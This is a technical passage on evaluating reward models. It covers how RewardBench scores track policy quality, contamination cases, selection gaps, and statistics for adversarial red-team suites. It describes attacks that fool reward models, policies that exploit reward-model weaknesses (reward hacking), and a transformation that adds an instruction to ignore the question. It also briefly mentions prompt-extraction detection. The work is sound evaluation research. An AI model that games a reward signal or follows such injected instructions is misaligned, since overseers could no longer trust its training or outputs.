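Comparing benchmark scores with how well reward models perform in use avoids having to decide which benchmark is right. Malik and colleagues did this first for best-of-N sampling, testing 113 reward models with 16 responses per prompt on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's average result across these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

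That is strong evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, though it shows little about differences between close competitors, since the 113 models varied widely in quality. The researchers also chose a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the choice of reward model made little difference.

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's results over nine tasks. Before this training, the policy scored 54.1.

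| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones from the same family | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork data | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

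RewardBench 2 identified the bad reward models but couldn't rank the good ones. Among the first nine, a score difference of almost 19 points had no visible effect on the policy. The result reported for each policy also comes from the best checkpoint found across various settings, which introduces a separate winner's curse and makes small differences between policies even less meaningful.

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's base and the policy. This looks like a shift gap, but if so, the gap must have opened up during training, as the policy's responses changed. In the best-of-16 test, the same three reward models scored responses from the same starting policy and did better than all the others. Another possibility is that ranking accuracy isn't enough.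 Malik and colleagues cite evidence that the spread of a reward model's scores also affects how well a policy learns.

A selection gap on RewardBench 2 is an unlikely explanation, because the Llama-based models also ranked at or near the top on RewardBench, RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE; Frick et al., 2024). Chance features of one benchmark's items would not produce high scores on all four.

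Frick and colleagues had earlier found a negative relationship between reward models' RewardBench scores and the performance of policies trained with them. They took nine popular reward models, most of them near the top of RewardBench, and used each to score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, they paired the model's highest-scoring response with one drawn at random from its ranking. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each model's pairs, using direct preference optimization. In September 2024, users of the website Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies, without knowing which was which.

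The table lists the seven reward models for which Liu and colleagues or *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* give a RewardBench score. The Arena score is a rating calculated from the votes, with a 95% margin of about ten points either way. The original Llama model scored 1178.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
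| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1172 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 1200 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 1204 |

The correlation for these seven models is −0.83. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.97 to −0.21. Their RewardBench scores also span only six points. The two Skywork models were trained on data that overlapped with RewardBench, but leaving them out changes the correlation only to −0.82, so this overlap can't fully explain the negative correlation.

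The result suggests that by late 2024, the highest RewardBench scores no longer indicated better reward models for this use, but it doesn't show why. The votes reflect what Chatbot Arena users like, while RewardBench mostly tests whether a reward model can spot errors, unsafe answers and responses to the wrong question. A reward model could get better at those tasks without getting better at predicting votes.

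Frick and colleagues then looked for measures that predict the votes better. The best reached correlations of about 0.8, but this search also had a selection problem, because their main comparison tested 74 combinations of metric and subject area on only nine reward models. If all 74 had been useless and independent of each other, the best would still have reached 0.75 about half the time. The real measures overlap heavily, which leaves less room for luck, but 0.8 is probably still too high.

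In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) also found that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of trained policies. They recommend building benchmarks from pairs that differ in correctness and as little else as possible, with several comparisons per prompt and responses from many different models. These changes would make a benchmark more relevant to training but wouldn't reduce a selection gap.

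### Leaked prompts

The best-documented contamination case involves Skywork's first collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, by Nathan Lambert, who helped create RewardBench, compared the collection's prompts with the benchmark's. A script flagged 5,402 training prompts that shared a run of at least seven words with a benchmark prompt. These matched 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, 530 of them in mathematics and code. Only 31 of the 319 adversarial LLMBar prompts had a match.

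The overlap with RewardBench seems to have been accidental. Most of it came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that researchers made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty conversation and having it generate the user's question. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced. Some of RewardBench's prompts also came from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

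Liu and colleagues removed the flagged Magpie Ultra pairs, 4,957 in all, and retrained both of their reward models. If the leak had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. Instead, they rose slightly:

| Model | | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Before | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B | After | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
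| 27B | Before | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B | After | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

The cleaned data still contained 445 flagged prompts from other sources, and also removing those made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues guess that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, so deleting them helped. The overall gains are about as large as the standard error of one score, and two training runs on the same data could also differ by that much.

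A likely reason the scores weren't inflated is that only the prompts had leaked. Llama had written the responses in the training pairs, and another reward model had chosen between them, so the training data didn't directly reveal which RewardBench responses were right. Overlap alone therefore doesn't prove that a score is inflated, though leaked response pairs with their labels could still inflate one.

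The same paper documents decisions that could produce a selection gap. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores. The standard Bradley–Terry loss scored 93.8 and the next two scored 93.7 and 93.6, differences too small to separate the methods. After releasing the models, the team filtered the training data further and reached 96.3 with the 27-billion-parameter model. It then added 20,000 previously discarded pairs, and the score rose to 96.8.

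The total gain from 93.8 is about six standard errors of a single score, so it is too large to be luck from trying a few datasets. It could be real progress, a closer fit to the particular preferences in RewardBench, or adaptive overfitting across many unreported attempts. Liu and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the high scores reflected overfitting or better reward signals, and held the models back for further testing. Testing on new pairs made by the RewardBench procedure could have helped settle the question.

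### Removing an irrelevant instruction

The second Skywork series raised similar doubts. Its flagship, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 40 million pairs, beat the earlier open reward models on all seven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) found the gains suspiciously large. Wang, who has developed competing reward models, could not search the training data for leaked items because Skywork had not released it.

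Wang therefore looked for a sign of overfitting in the model's behavior. JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks, has 154 knowledge questions that end with an instruction to repeat the chosen answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still stated its answer, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about as well as before.

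| Reward model | Drop in points | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B v2-40M (flagship) | 13.6 | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 8B v2 | 5.9 | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 5.8 | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.1 | 5.5 | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v2 | 4.6 | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The smaller drops serve as a baseline, so only the flagship's extra loss of about eight points needs explaining. Skywork released the v0.1 data in September 2024, around the time JudgeBench appeared, so exposure to JudgeBench probably didn't cause that model's drop. The repeated letters may simply make an answer easier to recognize.

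With 154 items, chance could account for some of the flagship's extra drop. The flagship lost 21 items and its closest sibling, Llama 3.1 8B v2, lost seven, a difference of 14. Wang doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction. If neither model gained any items and their changes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(21 + 7), or 5.3 items, and the difference is 2.6 standard errors. If each model also gained five items and lost five more, the standard error rises to 6.9 items and the difference falls to 2.0 standard errors. The extra drop is therefore probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

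Its cause is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues trained the flagship on 14 million pairs that they did not use for its sibling. They took these pairs from a discarded pool and swapped the better and worse responses. The pairs may have included JudgeBench questions, or other questions with the same instruction. The benchmark could also have influenced development, since Liu and colleagues report average scores on six benchmarks, including JudgeBench, at successive stages, though they don't say that they used those scores to choose the data.

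Wang's test can't distinguish these possibilities, but new knowledge questions with the five-letter instruction could help. If the flagship did equally well on them, it would have learned a format that runs through the whole test. Its selection gap would be zero, and the weakness would appear as a shift gap when users asked questions without the instruction. If the flagship did well only on the original 154 questions, contamination or adaptive overfitting would be more likely.

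Wang writes that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark and that the test's design was not perfect. The post more confidently describes the flagship as "substantially more overfitted" than its siblings. That is reasonable if overfitting includes any reliance on the test's format, but the result doesn't establish overfitting to the particular items.

### A judge tuned on 15 cases

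*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) compares performance inside and outside a tuning set, though it studies a language-model judge, not a reward model. The judge rated code from 1 to 5. After prompt tuning on 15 code directories, it gave exactly the reference rating on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched the reference on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

The full set included the 15 tuning cases. If the judge still matched 12 of those (80%), it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). A selection gap would produce this kind of drop. But 12 out of 15 is a very imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%, even before allowing for the choice of prompt.

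The reference ratings also came from different sources in the two groups. Senior engineers rated the 15 tuning cases, and a language model calibrated to their ratings rated the other 39. The judge may have agreed less often with the second group's ratings because a model produced them. Wahi discloses this problem but still describes the drop as overfitting to the tuning subset.

The 51.9% isn't a held-out result either, because it was the best of six rounds of prompt changes, all scored on the full 54 cases. The first round scored 46.3%, so the improvement was only three cases. Wahi's result is a good warning about tuning on 15 examples, but it can't show how much a developer would overfit a suite of 1,000 pairs.

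### The missing experiment

None of these findings isolates adaptive overfitting, because each comparison changed something besides the items, such as the subject matter, the wording, the training data or the source of the labels. There is fairly good evidence that high benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning, and that RewardBench in particular lost much of its value for ranking the best models. It is unknown how much of that came from reusing the same items.

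A direct test would need a fresh suite made by the same recipe and a complete record of development:

1. Build 2,000 pairs by one procedure, including all filtering, and split them at random into a working suite and a fresh suite. Keep variants of the same question together.
2. Develop reward models for ten rounds of 20 checkpoints, using only the working suite. Save every checkpoint, the order in which it was tested and the results the developer saw.
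3. When development is over, score all 200 checkpoints on the fresh suite.
4. Compare how much accuracy rose on each suite between the first checkpoint and the final choice.

Splitting the pairs at the start avoids the mismatch in difficulty that Engstrom and colleagues found in the rebuilt ImageNet test. Leftover material from an existing benchmark would not be a suitable substitute. Malik and colleagues, for example, cut about 3,000 candidate prompts to 1,865, and the rejected prompts had failed checks that the others passed.

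One suite may happen to be easier than the other, which would raise the scores of early and late checkpoints alike. Comparing the gains on each suite largely cancels out this difference. If the working-suite score rose from 80% to 88% and the fresh-suite score from 79% to 84%, the gains would be eight and five points, and the estimated selection gap would be three points.

One project could detect only a large gap between the gains on the working and fresh suites. Suppose each suite has 1,000 pairs and the first and final checkpoints disagree on 100 of them. Each gain then has a standard error of about one point, and the difference between the gains has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the gap would have to be about 2.8 points to be distinguishable from chance. Making the fresh suite ten times larger would lower this threshold only to about 2.1 points, because the working suite would be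 no larger. Ten projects with separate suites could detect an average gap of about 0.9 points.

Separating adaptive overfitting from the winner's curse requires a control group in which developers fix all ten training plans in advance and then choose among the same number of checkpoints. The difference between the groups' average gaps would estimate the effect of adaptivity, provided that checkpoints resembled one another about as much, and varied in quality about as much, in one group as in the other.

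With ten projects in each group and ten training runs per project, the experiment would need 200 runs, compared with about 120 in Malik and colleagues' study. The main obstacle would probably be writing and checking 20,000 adversarial pairs.

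## How adversarial suites differ from image test sets

Since reuse caused so little overfitting on the large image tests, reusing a red-team suite might seem safe as well. That inference depends on four premises:

1. The suite has many independent items.
2. The items come from a stable population, so failures in use resemble failures on the suite.
3. Developers see only total scores.
4. Developers want the highest average score.

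*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets similar conditions for any safety test. The sample must be large enough, the inputs must represent those in use, and good results must carry over to inputs outside the test. The large image test sets fit the four premises fairly well, except that researchers could study individual mistakes.

### How many independent items?

A reward model tends to get most of the pairs in an attack family right or most of them wrong. Suppose n pairs form families of m pairs each. Each result has variance v, any two results in a family have correlation r, and different families are independent. The variance of a family's total is then the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rv:

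mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv[1 + (m − 1)r]

With n/m families, the number of correct pairs has a variance of nv[1 + (m − 1)r], compared with nv if all the pairs were independent. The correlation therefore costs as much precision as cutting the suite to

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Kish. If the example suite has 20 families of 50 pairs and r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the 1,000 pairs count as about 64 independent pairs. At 80% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 5.0 points.

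| Correlation within a family | Spread of accuracy between families (standard deviation) | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 0.05 | 9 points | 290 | 2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 13 points | 169 | 3.1 points |
| 0.3 | 22 points | 64 | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 40 points | 20 | 8.9 points |

Readers can use the second column to judge whether a value of r is plausible. A correlation of 0.3 means that a family's accuracy typically differs from the average by about 22 points. Gaps at least that large do occur, since one reward model scored 53 points below its overall result on a RewardHackBench family.

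Nobody seems to have published the within-family correlation, r, for the attack families in a reward-model suite, but Miller gives figures for other tests. MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping by question multiplied its standard error by 1.88, which implies an r of about 0.28. The factor was 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, and 3.05 on DROP, another reading test. Kaur applies the formula for grouped samples, as a rough guide, to red-team prompts written from templates. With 25 prompts per template and r = 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one.

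Writing more pairs for the same families barely raises the effective sample size. With 500 pairs in each of the 20 families, the suite would have 10,000 pairs, the minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggest, but its effective sample size would rise only from 64 to 66. Spreading the original 1,000 pairs over 200 families of five pairs each would raise it to 455.

This assumes that the 20 families are a sample from a wider range of attacks. If the developer cares only about these 20, differences between them are not sampling error, and the standard error is about 1.1 points, slightly less than for independent pairs. The larger figure applies when the developer wants to know how the reward model would handle kinds of attack not yet in the suite, which is usually the reason for red-teaming.

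The same distinction affects comparisons between candidates. Suppose new training data corrects 40 pairs in one family and changes nothing else, raising the suite score by four points. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.6 points. Miller's formula for grouped items, which sums the differences within each family before squaring them, gives a standard error of 3.9 points. The developer has good evidence that the new data fixed that family, but very little that it helped with others.

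With only 20 families, the standard error is unreliable. According to *GYROval*, the usual standard error estimates for grouped data are too low when there are few groups, and the standard minimum is about 50 groups. In the simulations with grouped questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

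The assumption of many independent items therefore fails for a suite like this one, which makes the selection gap larger. If 20 candidates are equally good and their sampling errors are unrelated, the top score exceeds that candidate's true score by an average of 9.4 points instead of 2.4. Neighbouring checkpoints share much of their sampling error, so the real excess would be smaller, but it would still grow with the design effect if the differences between checkpoints clustered by family.

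### Suites built against one model

The builders of a red-team suite often look for pairs that fool a particular reward model, whereas image classifiers had no influence on which photographs people took. Suppose a team drafts many pairs and keeps only those that an old reward model gets wrong. The old model and a new one are each right on 80% of the drafts. On the finished suite, the old model scores 0%, while the new one scores 80% if its errors are unrelated to the old model's. Real models share some errors, which would lower the new model's score, but it would still score higher than the old one because its errors fall on different pairs. If the team had built the suite by attacking the new model instead, the scores would have been reversed.

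Reward models seem to have different weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack a target reward model. The attacker earns reward for responses that the target rates above average and a second reward model rates poorly. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had people judge 50 pairs of responses for each attack method. In 79% to 100% of the Adv-RM pairs, the target had preferred the response that people judged worse. One model gave overly high scores to responses that repeated the question, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models.

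Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, reached a similar conclusion with a method called REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to steer generation towards responses that it scores wrongly. They compared it with random changes and with prompts based on known attributes of good answers, neither of which uses the reward model. The simpler methods could find bad responses that scored too high, but they mostly missed good responses that scored too low. A suite written without using any model would not favor one over another, but it would probably miss some faults in all of them.

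Learned attacks can't simply replace a fixed suite. Kaur shows that an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about which models are safe. An attack that works on every reward model is useful for finding faults, but its success rate doesn't help a developer choose between candidates.

### Repairing the list

Developers can retrain a reward model to remove a fault they know about. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the training data, labeled as the worse responses, then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning with the repaired reward models kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary ones.

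That is real progress, but a reward model may still have faults after attacks stop succeeding. The attacker searches for disagreement between two reward models, so it can miss a fault that both share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. A policy in training can still exploit that fault, because training makes any high-scoring response more likely, whether or not anyone has identified its weakness.

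Suppose a developer repairs the five weakest of the suite's 20 families, raising accuracy on each from 50% to 90%. The suite score rises by ten points, but if accuracy on new families rises by only three, the other seven points do not carry over. How the team built the suite determines whether those seven points are a selection gap or a shift gap. If repeating the team's procedure would produce new families, the developer has overfitted to a sample of 20, and the seven points are a selection gap. If it would produce more pairs in the same 20 families, the repair is genuine for that population, and the seven points are a shift gap. A fresh suite built the same way would reveal the problem only in the first case.

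### Twenty-eight small changes

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured how far accuracy falls when pairs differ slightly from the original population. They altered RewardBench pairs with 28 transformations that should not change which response is better. Nine use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Ten imitate natural variation, including paraphrases and typing errors. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety questions. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models. Seven give scores, and three are language models that name the better response.

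The table shows how much accuracy fell for five of the transformations. A negative figure means that a model did better after the change.

| Change | Smallest fall, in points | Median fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| One word deleted at random | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer formats swapped in maths | −1 | 10.5 | 23 |
| Better response placed before the question, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 | 13.5 | 43 |
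| Misleading comments in code | 35 | 60 | 86 |

The format swap exposes a flaw in RewardBench. In every maths pair, the right response puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues exchanged the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from above 95% to 73%. This was the largest fall, and the InternLM2 20B model gained about a point, so the Skywork result overstates how much a typical model relied on the format. The shared format also links the maths pairs, just as a shared weakness links an attack family, because a model that relies on it gains on all of them at once.

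The scoring model that did best on the original pairs also lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer choosing by RewardBench score could therefore have picked a different model after a harmless change to the text.

Wu and colleagues suggest that high RewardBench scores may partly reflect overfitting. Their results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of selection, because a reward model never tested on RewardBench might be just as sensitive to format if its training data had the same pattern. The drop in scores when formats are swapped is better described as a shift gap, since new maths pairs made by the original procedure would have the same boxes and headings. Some of the transformations are also harsher than anything a user would type, although Wu and colleagues expect attacks trained against a particular model to do more damage.

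### Do repairs carry over?

The same study has evidence that repairing one weakness can help with others. If it never did, a fixed suite would be nearly useless as a guide to unlisted attacks. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on the usual data plus a paraphrase of each response, with a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. They then tested it on all the transformations, most of which look nothing like a paraphrase.

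| RewardBench section | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on transformed pairs | Loss from transformations other than paraphrase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 21.9 → 16.6 |

In Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar transformations roughly halved. But about half of that improvement came from accuracy on the original pairs falling by 4.2 points, and the rest from accuracy on the transformed pairs rising by 3.6. In Safety, accuracy fell on both the original and transformed pairs. Oddly, the Chat Hard drop from paraphrasing itself barely changed, going from 6.6 points to 6.4. The benefit in use was modest. When another language model compared the outputs of policies that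 used the two reward models, it picked those from the paraphrase-trained one in up to 59% of cases.

REFORM gives similar support. Pathmanathan and Huang added about 10% more training pairs, all built from faults their method had found. On average, the retrained reward models were more robust to four other kinds of change, including padding and misspelling, but not to capitalization. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops could be due to chance.

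The broadest gains come from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They trained on pairs in which a language model had rewritten a response to make it better or worse in one respect that matters, such as accuracy, rather than training against a list of superficial features. Other pairs put two responses under an unrelated question and were labeled ties. On a reconstruction of reWordBench, their best reward model beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations. Its accuracy was still about 20% lower there than on RewardBench, compared with 22% lower for their main baseline.

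The assumption of a stable population therefore only partly fails. A suite built from known faults tends to overstate how well a repaired model will resist new ones, which increases the shift gap. Repairs that carry over to new faults reduce this gap, and broad training methods seem to carry over better than fixes for particular faults.

### Developers who see the failures

Reward-model developers usually look at individual results as well as total scores, because a red-team suite is most useful when it shows which attacks work. Image researchers also looked at individual results and still overfitted little, so hiding them is not essential on a test with tens of thousands of independent items. Hiding them matters more on a test whose scores are only as precise as those from 64 independent items.

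Developers also respond to failures differently in the two fields. Most progress on ImageNet came from new architectures and training methods, which affect many classes at once. A reward-model developer who sees a model do poorly on one family can write training pairs for just that family. Bukharin and colleagues found that about 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best policies and that adding more made them worse. They suspect the examples were too alike and caused overfitting.

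Bukharin and colleagues also show that a total score may barely reflect a useful repair. Adv-RM raised the RewardBench score only from 83.3 to 84.0, although the reward models lasted much longer in reinforcement learning. The researchers had used RewardBench scores, computed every ten steps, to choose among checkpoints. A developer who relied on the total alone could easily have passed over the more robust model.

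Most reward-model teams use detailed feedback from the suite because withholding it can leave a serious fault unrepaired. However, that feedback also raises the risk of a selection gap.

### The weakest family

An image classifier that fails on one class in a thousand loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. But one serious weakness in a reward model can ruin a training run, because the policy may learn to produce little except outputs that exploit it. The lowest family score therefore seems a better guide than the average for choosing a reward model.

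The lowest family score is also much noisier than the total score. Suppose a reward model has a population accuracy of 80% in each of the 20 families. With 50 pairs per family, each family score has a standard error of 5.7 points. The lowest of the 20 averages 69%, so the model appears to have a weak family when it has none. Across suites, the lowest score has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 1.3 for the total. If one family really were ten points weaker than the rest, it would score lowest only about half the time.

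Choosing candidates by their lowest family score also adds a winner's curse. Among 20 equally good candidates with unrelated errors, the highest of these lowest scores would be about 74%. The weak point would appear to improve by about five points even though the models hadn't changed. The reported figure would still be below the true 80%, because picking the lowest family lowers it more than picking the best candidate raises it.

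*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looks for weak points more carefully. It applies ten kinds of change to the same pairs, such as typing errors in the prompt or synonyms in the responses. For each pair, it calculates the probability that the reward model gives to the better response before and after the change. This can reveal a loss of confidence even when the model still ranks the pair correctly.

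To test whether the average loss could be due to chance, Reward Auditor randomly reverses the sign of each pair's difference and recalculates the result many times. If nine of 999 random versions have a loss at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. A weakness counts only if the average loss divided by its standard deviation is also large enough to matter.

Ten tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time for a model with no weakness, if the tests were independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses. With ten tests and a limit of 5%, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.005k, and reports the k weaknesses with the smallest p-values. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above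 0.05, it reports three. Zang and colleagues use a version that relaxes the limit for groups of changes in which weaknesses seem common.

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models. On ordinary chat, 22 showed a significant loss under at least one change, and the pattern varied between models. Rewording or translating the responses did more harm than adding noise to the prompts. They also used ten of the reward models to train policies in altered conditions. The reward models with more weaknesses produced worse policies, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This probably overstates the relationship across all reward models, because they picked five with low risk and five with high risk.

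The correction covers the ten changes in one audit, but not repeated audits in which a developer repairs the reported weaknesses and tests each new candidate on the same pairs. The sign-reversal test also treats pairs as independent, so it would report too many weaknesses on a suite with closely related items.

An audit can also miss faults outside its list. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was one of the four models with no significant weakness on ordinary chat, but it was also the model that Adv-RM fooled in every pair that people judged.

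## Selecting reward models with a limited suite

A team with only one suite of 1,000 pairs must use it to find faults, rank candidates and report a final score. These uses conflict because a developer who reads a misclassified pair will usually train the model to correct that error, and the model's result on that pair is then a poor predictor of how it will do on new ones. The table compares six precautions.

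| Precaution | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed suite, scored once at the end | A selection gap in the final score | Pairs that can't help development | Poor choices along the way, and any shift gap |
| Split by attack family | Credit for repairs that work only on known attacks | Precision, since each part has fewer families | Attacks outside every family |
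| Fresh pairs from the same recipe | Dependence on accidents of the old pairs | Writing and review | Faults in the recipe |
| Coarse feedback | Close fitting to the pairs | Diagnosis | The winner's curse |
| Query log and budget | Unnoticed reuse | A new suite when the budget runs out | Bias within the budget |
| Tie rule | Decisions based on noise | Small real gains | Which tied candidate is best |

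### Budgets and ties

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a query budget into software. One team holds the test set, and another submits models and learns only whether each one passed. When the budget runs out, the system signals that a new test set is needed, and the developers can use the old one as development data.

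In the earlier counting argument, H pass-or-fail answers allow at most 2^H histories, which limits how far a score can overstate population accuracy, with failure probability δ:

ε = √((H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For 32 queries on 1,000 independent pairs at 95% confidence, the limit is 11.2 points. It falls to 5.7 points if the team retires the suite after the first pass. Every answer before that pass is "fail", so the developer could have reached only one candidate at each step, or 32 in all. Retiring the suite after a pass suits rare, large milestones because each success uses up a suite. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) acknowledges that this is another worst-case limit, so it is stricter than most teams need.

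Renggli and colleagues thought 30,000 to 60,000 labels per 32 evaluations was practical, at two seconds a label. A pair about eviction law takes far longer to check. But another of their methods for reducing labeling does work for reward models. To compare two models, reviewers need to check only the items on which the models disagree. If two finalists disagree on 10% of 3,000 fresh pairs, reviewing those 300 is enough to estimate the difference between their scores with a standard error of about 0.6 points, provided the pairs are independent. Measuring either model's absolute score would still require reviewing all 3,000.

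A tie rule needs fewer resources than any of these methods. The developer treats a candidate as tied with the leader if their paired difference is below 1.96 standard errors, then chooses among the tied candidates by a criterion fixed in advance, such as the earliest checkpoint. For example, if 20 checkpoints are equally good and any two differ on 40 of the 1,000 pairs, the top score is about 0.8 points too high on average. The tie margin is 1.2 points, so around 16 of the 20 tie, and the earliest of those scores only about 0.15 points too high. However, a checkpoint that is really one point better than a rival would still count as tied about two times in three.

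Such a rule would have filtered out small, unreliable gains in one competition entry. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) checked the entry's development decisions against the competition's private data. Changes that moved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to hold up, and smaller ones did not. A public gain of 0.003 had only a 60% to 70% chance of being a real improvement, although the entrant could measure effects to five decimal places on the leaderboard.

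### Keeping whole families apart

The obvious way to divide a suite is at random, item by item. Liu and colleagues did this for the professional pairs in RewardHackBench, putting 20% of each category into training, 10% into development and 70% into testing. Their repair method, HARVE, uses the training pairs that fool a reward model to find internal directions associated with its errors, then removes those directions from the final layer. The split measures how well the repair works on new pairs with the same weaknesses, but provides little evidence about weaknesses absent from the training pairs. The general-purpose pairs, all kept for testing, are a better guide to those.

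New weaknesses can appear after a reward model is repaired. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on exploits that a policy had discovered. A policy trained against the retrained model also exploited it, mostly in different ways. A suite made from the first exploits would have missed most of the new ones.

How data is split between training and test sets can change a result substantially. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tested detectors of attacks on AI agents, scored by the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case. With a random split, one detector scored 0.898. When no task appeared in both training and test data, it scored 0.640, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The score of a detector that also used the content of the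 traffic fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

Some systems perform almost as well on attack families left out of their training. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector of attempts to extract hidden instructions caught 99.98% of attacks from such families. A team therefore can't assume a standard drop in performance on new families and has to measure its own. Other groupings may matter too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) holds out one source dataset at a time, a finer division than attack categories. In a red-team suite, pairs that share a template or a generating model should likewise stay on the same side of the split.

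### A plan for 20 families

Suppose the 1,000 pairs form 20 families of 50. One reasonable plan gives six families to development, eight to selection and six to the sealed suite. The team assigns them at random, after grouping similar families so that no part gets all the attacks of one kind. It then works as follows:

1. In each round, developers score all 20 checkpoints on the development families and read every error.
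2. They nominate up to three checkpoints. Someone outside the development team scores these on the selection families and reports only whether one of them beat the current best by more than the tie margin, and if so which.
3. After the last round, the team freezes its choice and scores it once on the sealed suite, together with the reward model it would replace.

| Part | Pairs | Comparison | Gap needed to reach 1.96 standard errors |
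|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 300 | One family, two candidates disagreeing on 10 of its 50 pairs | 12 points |
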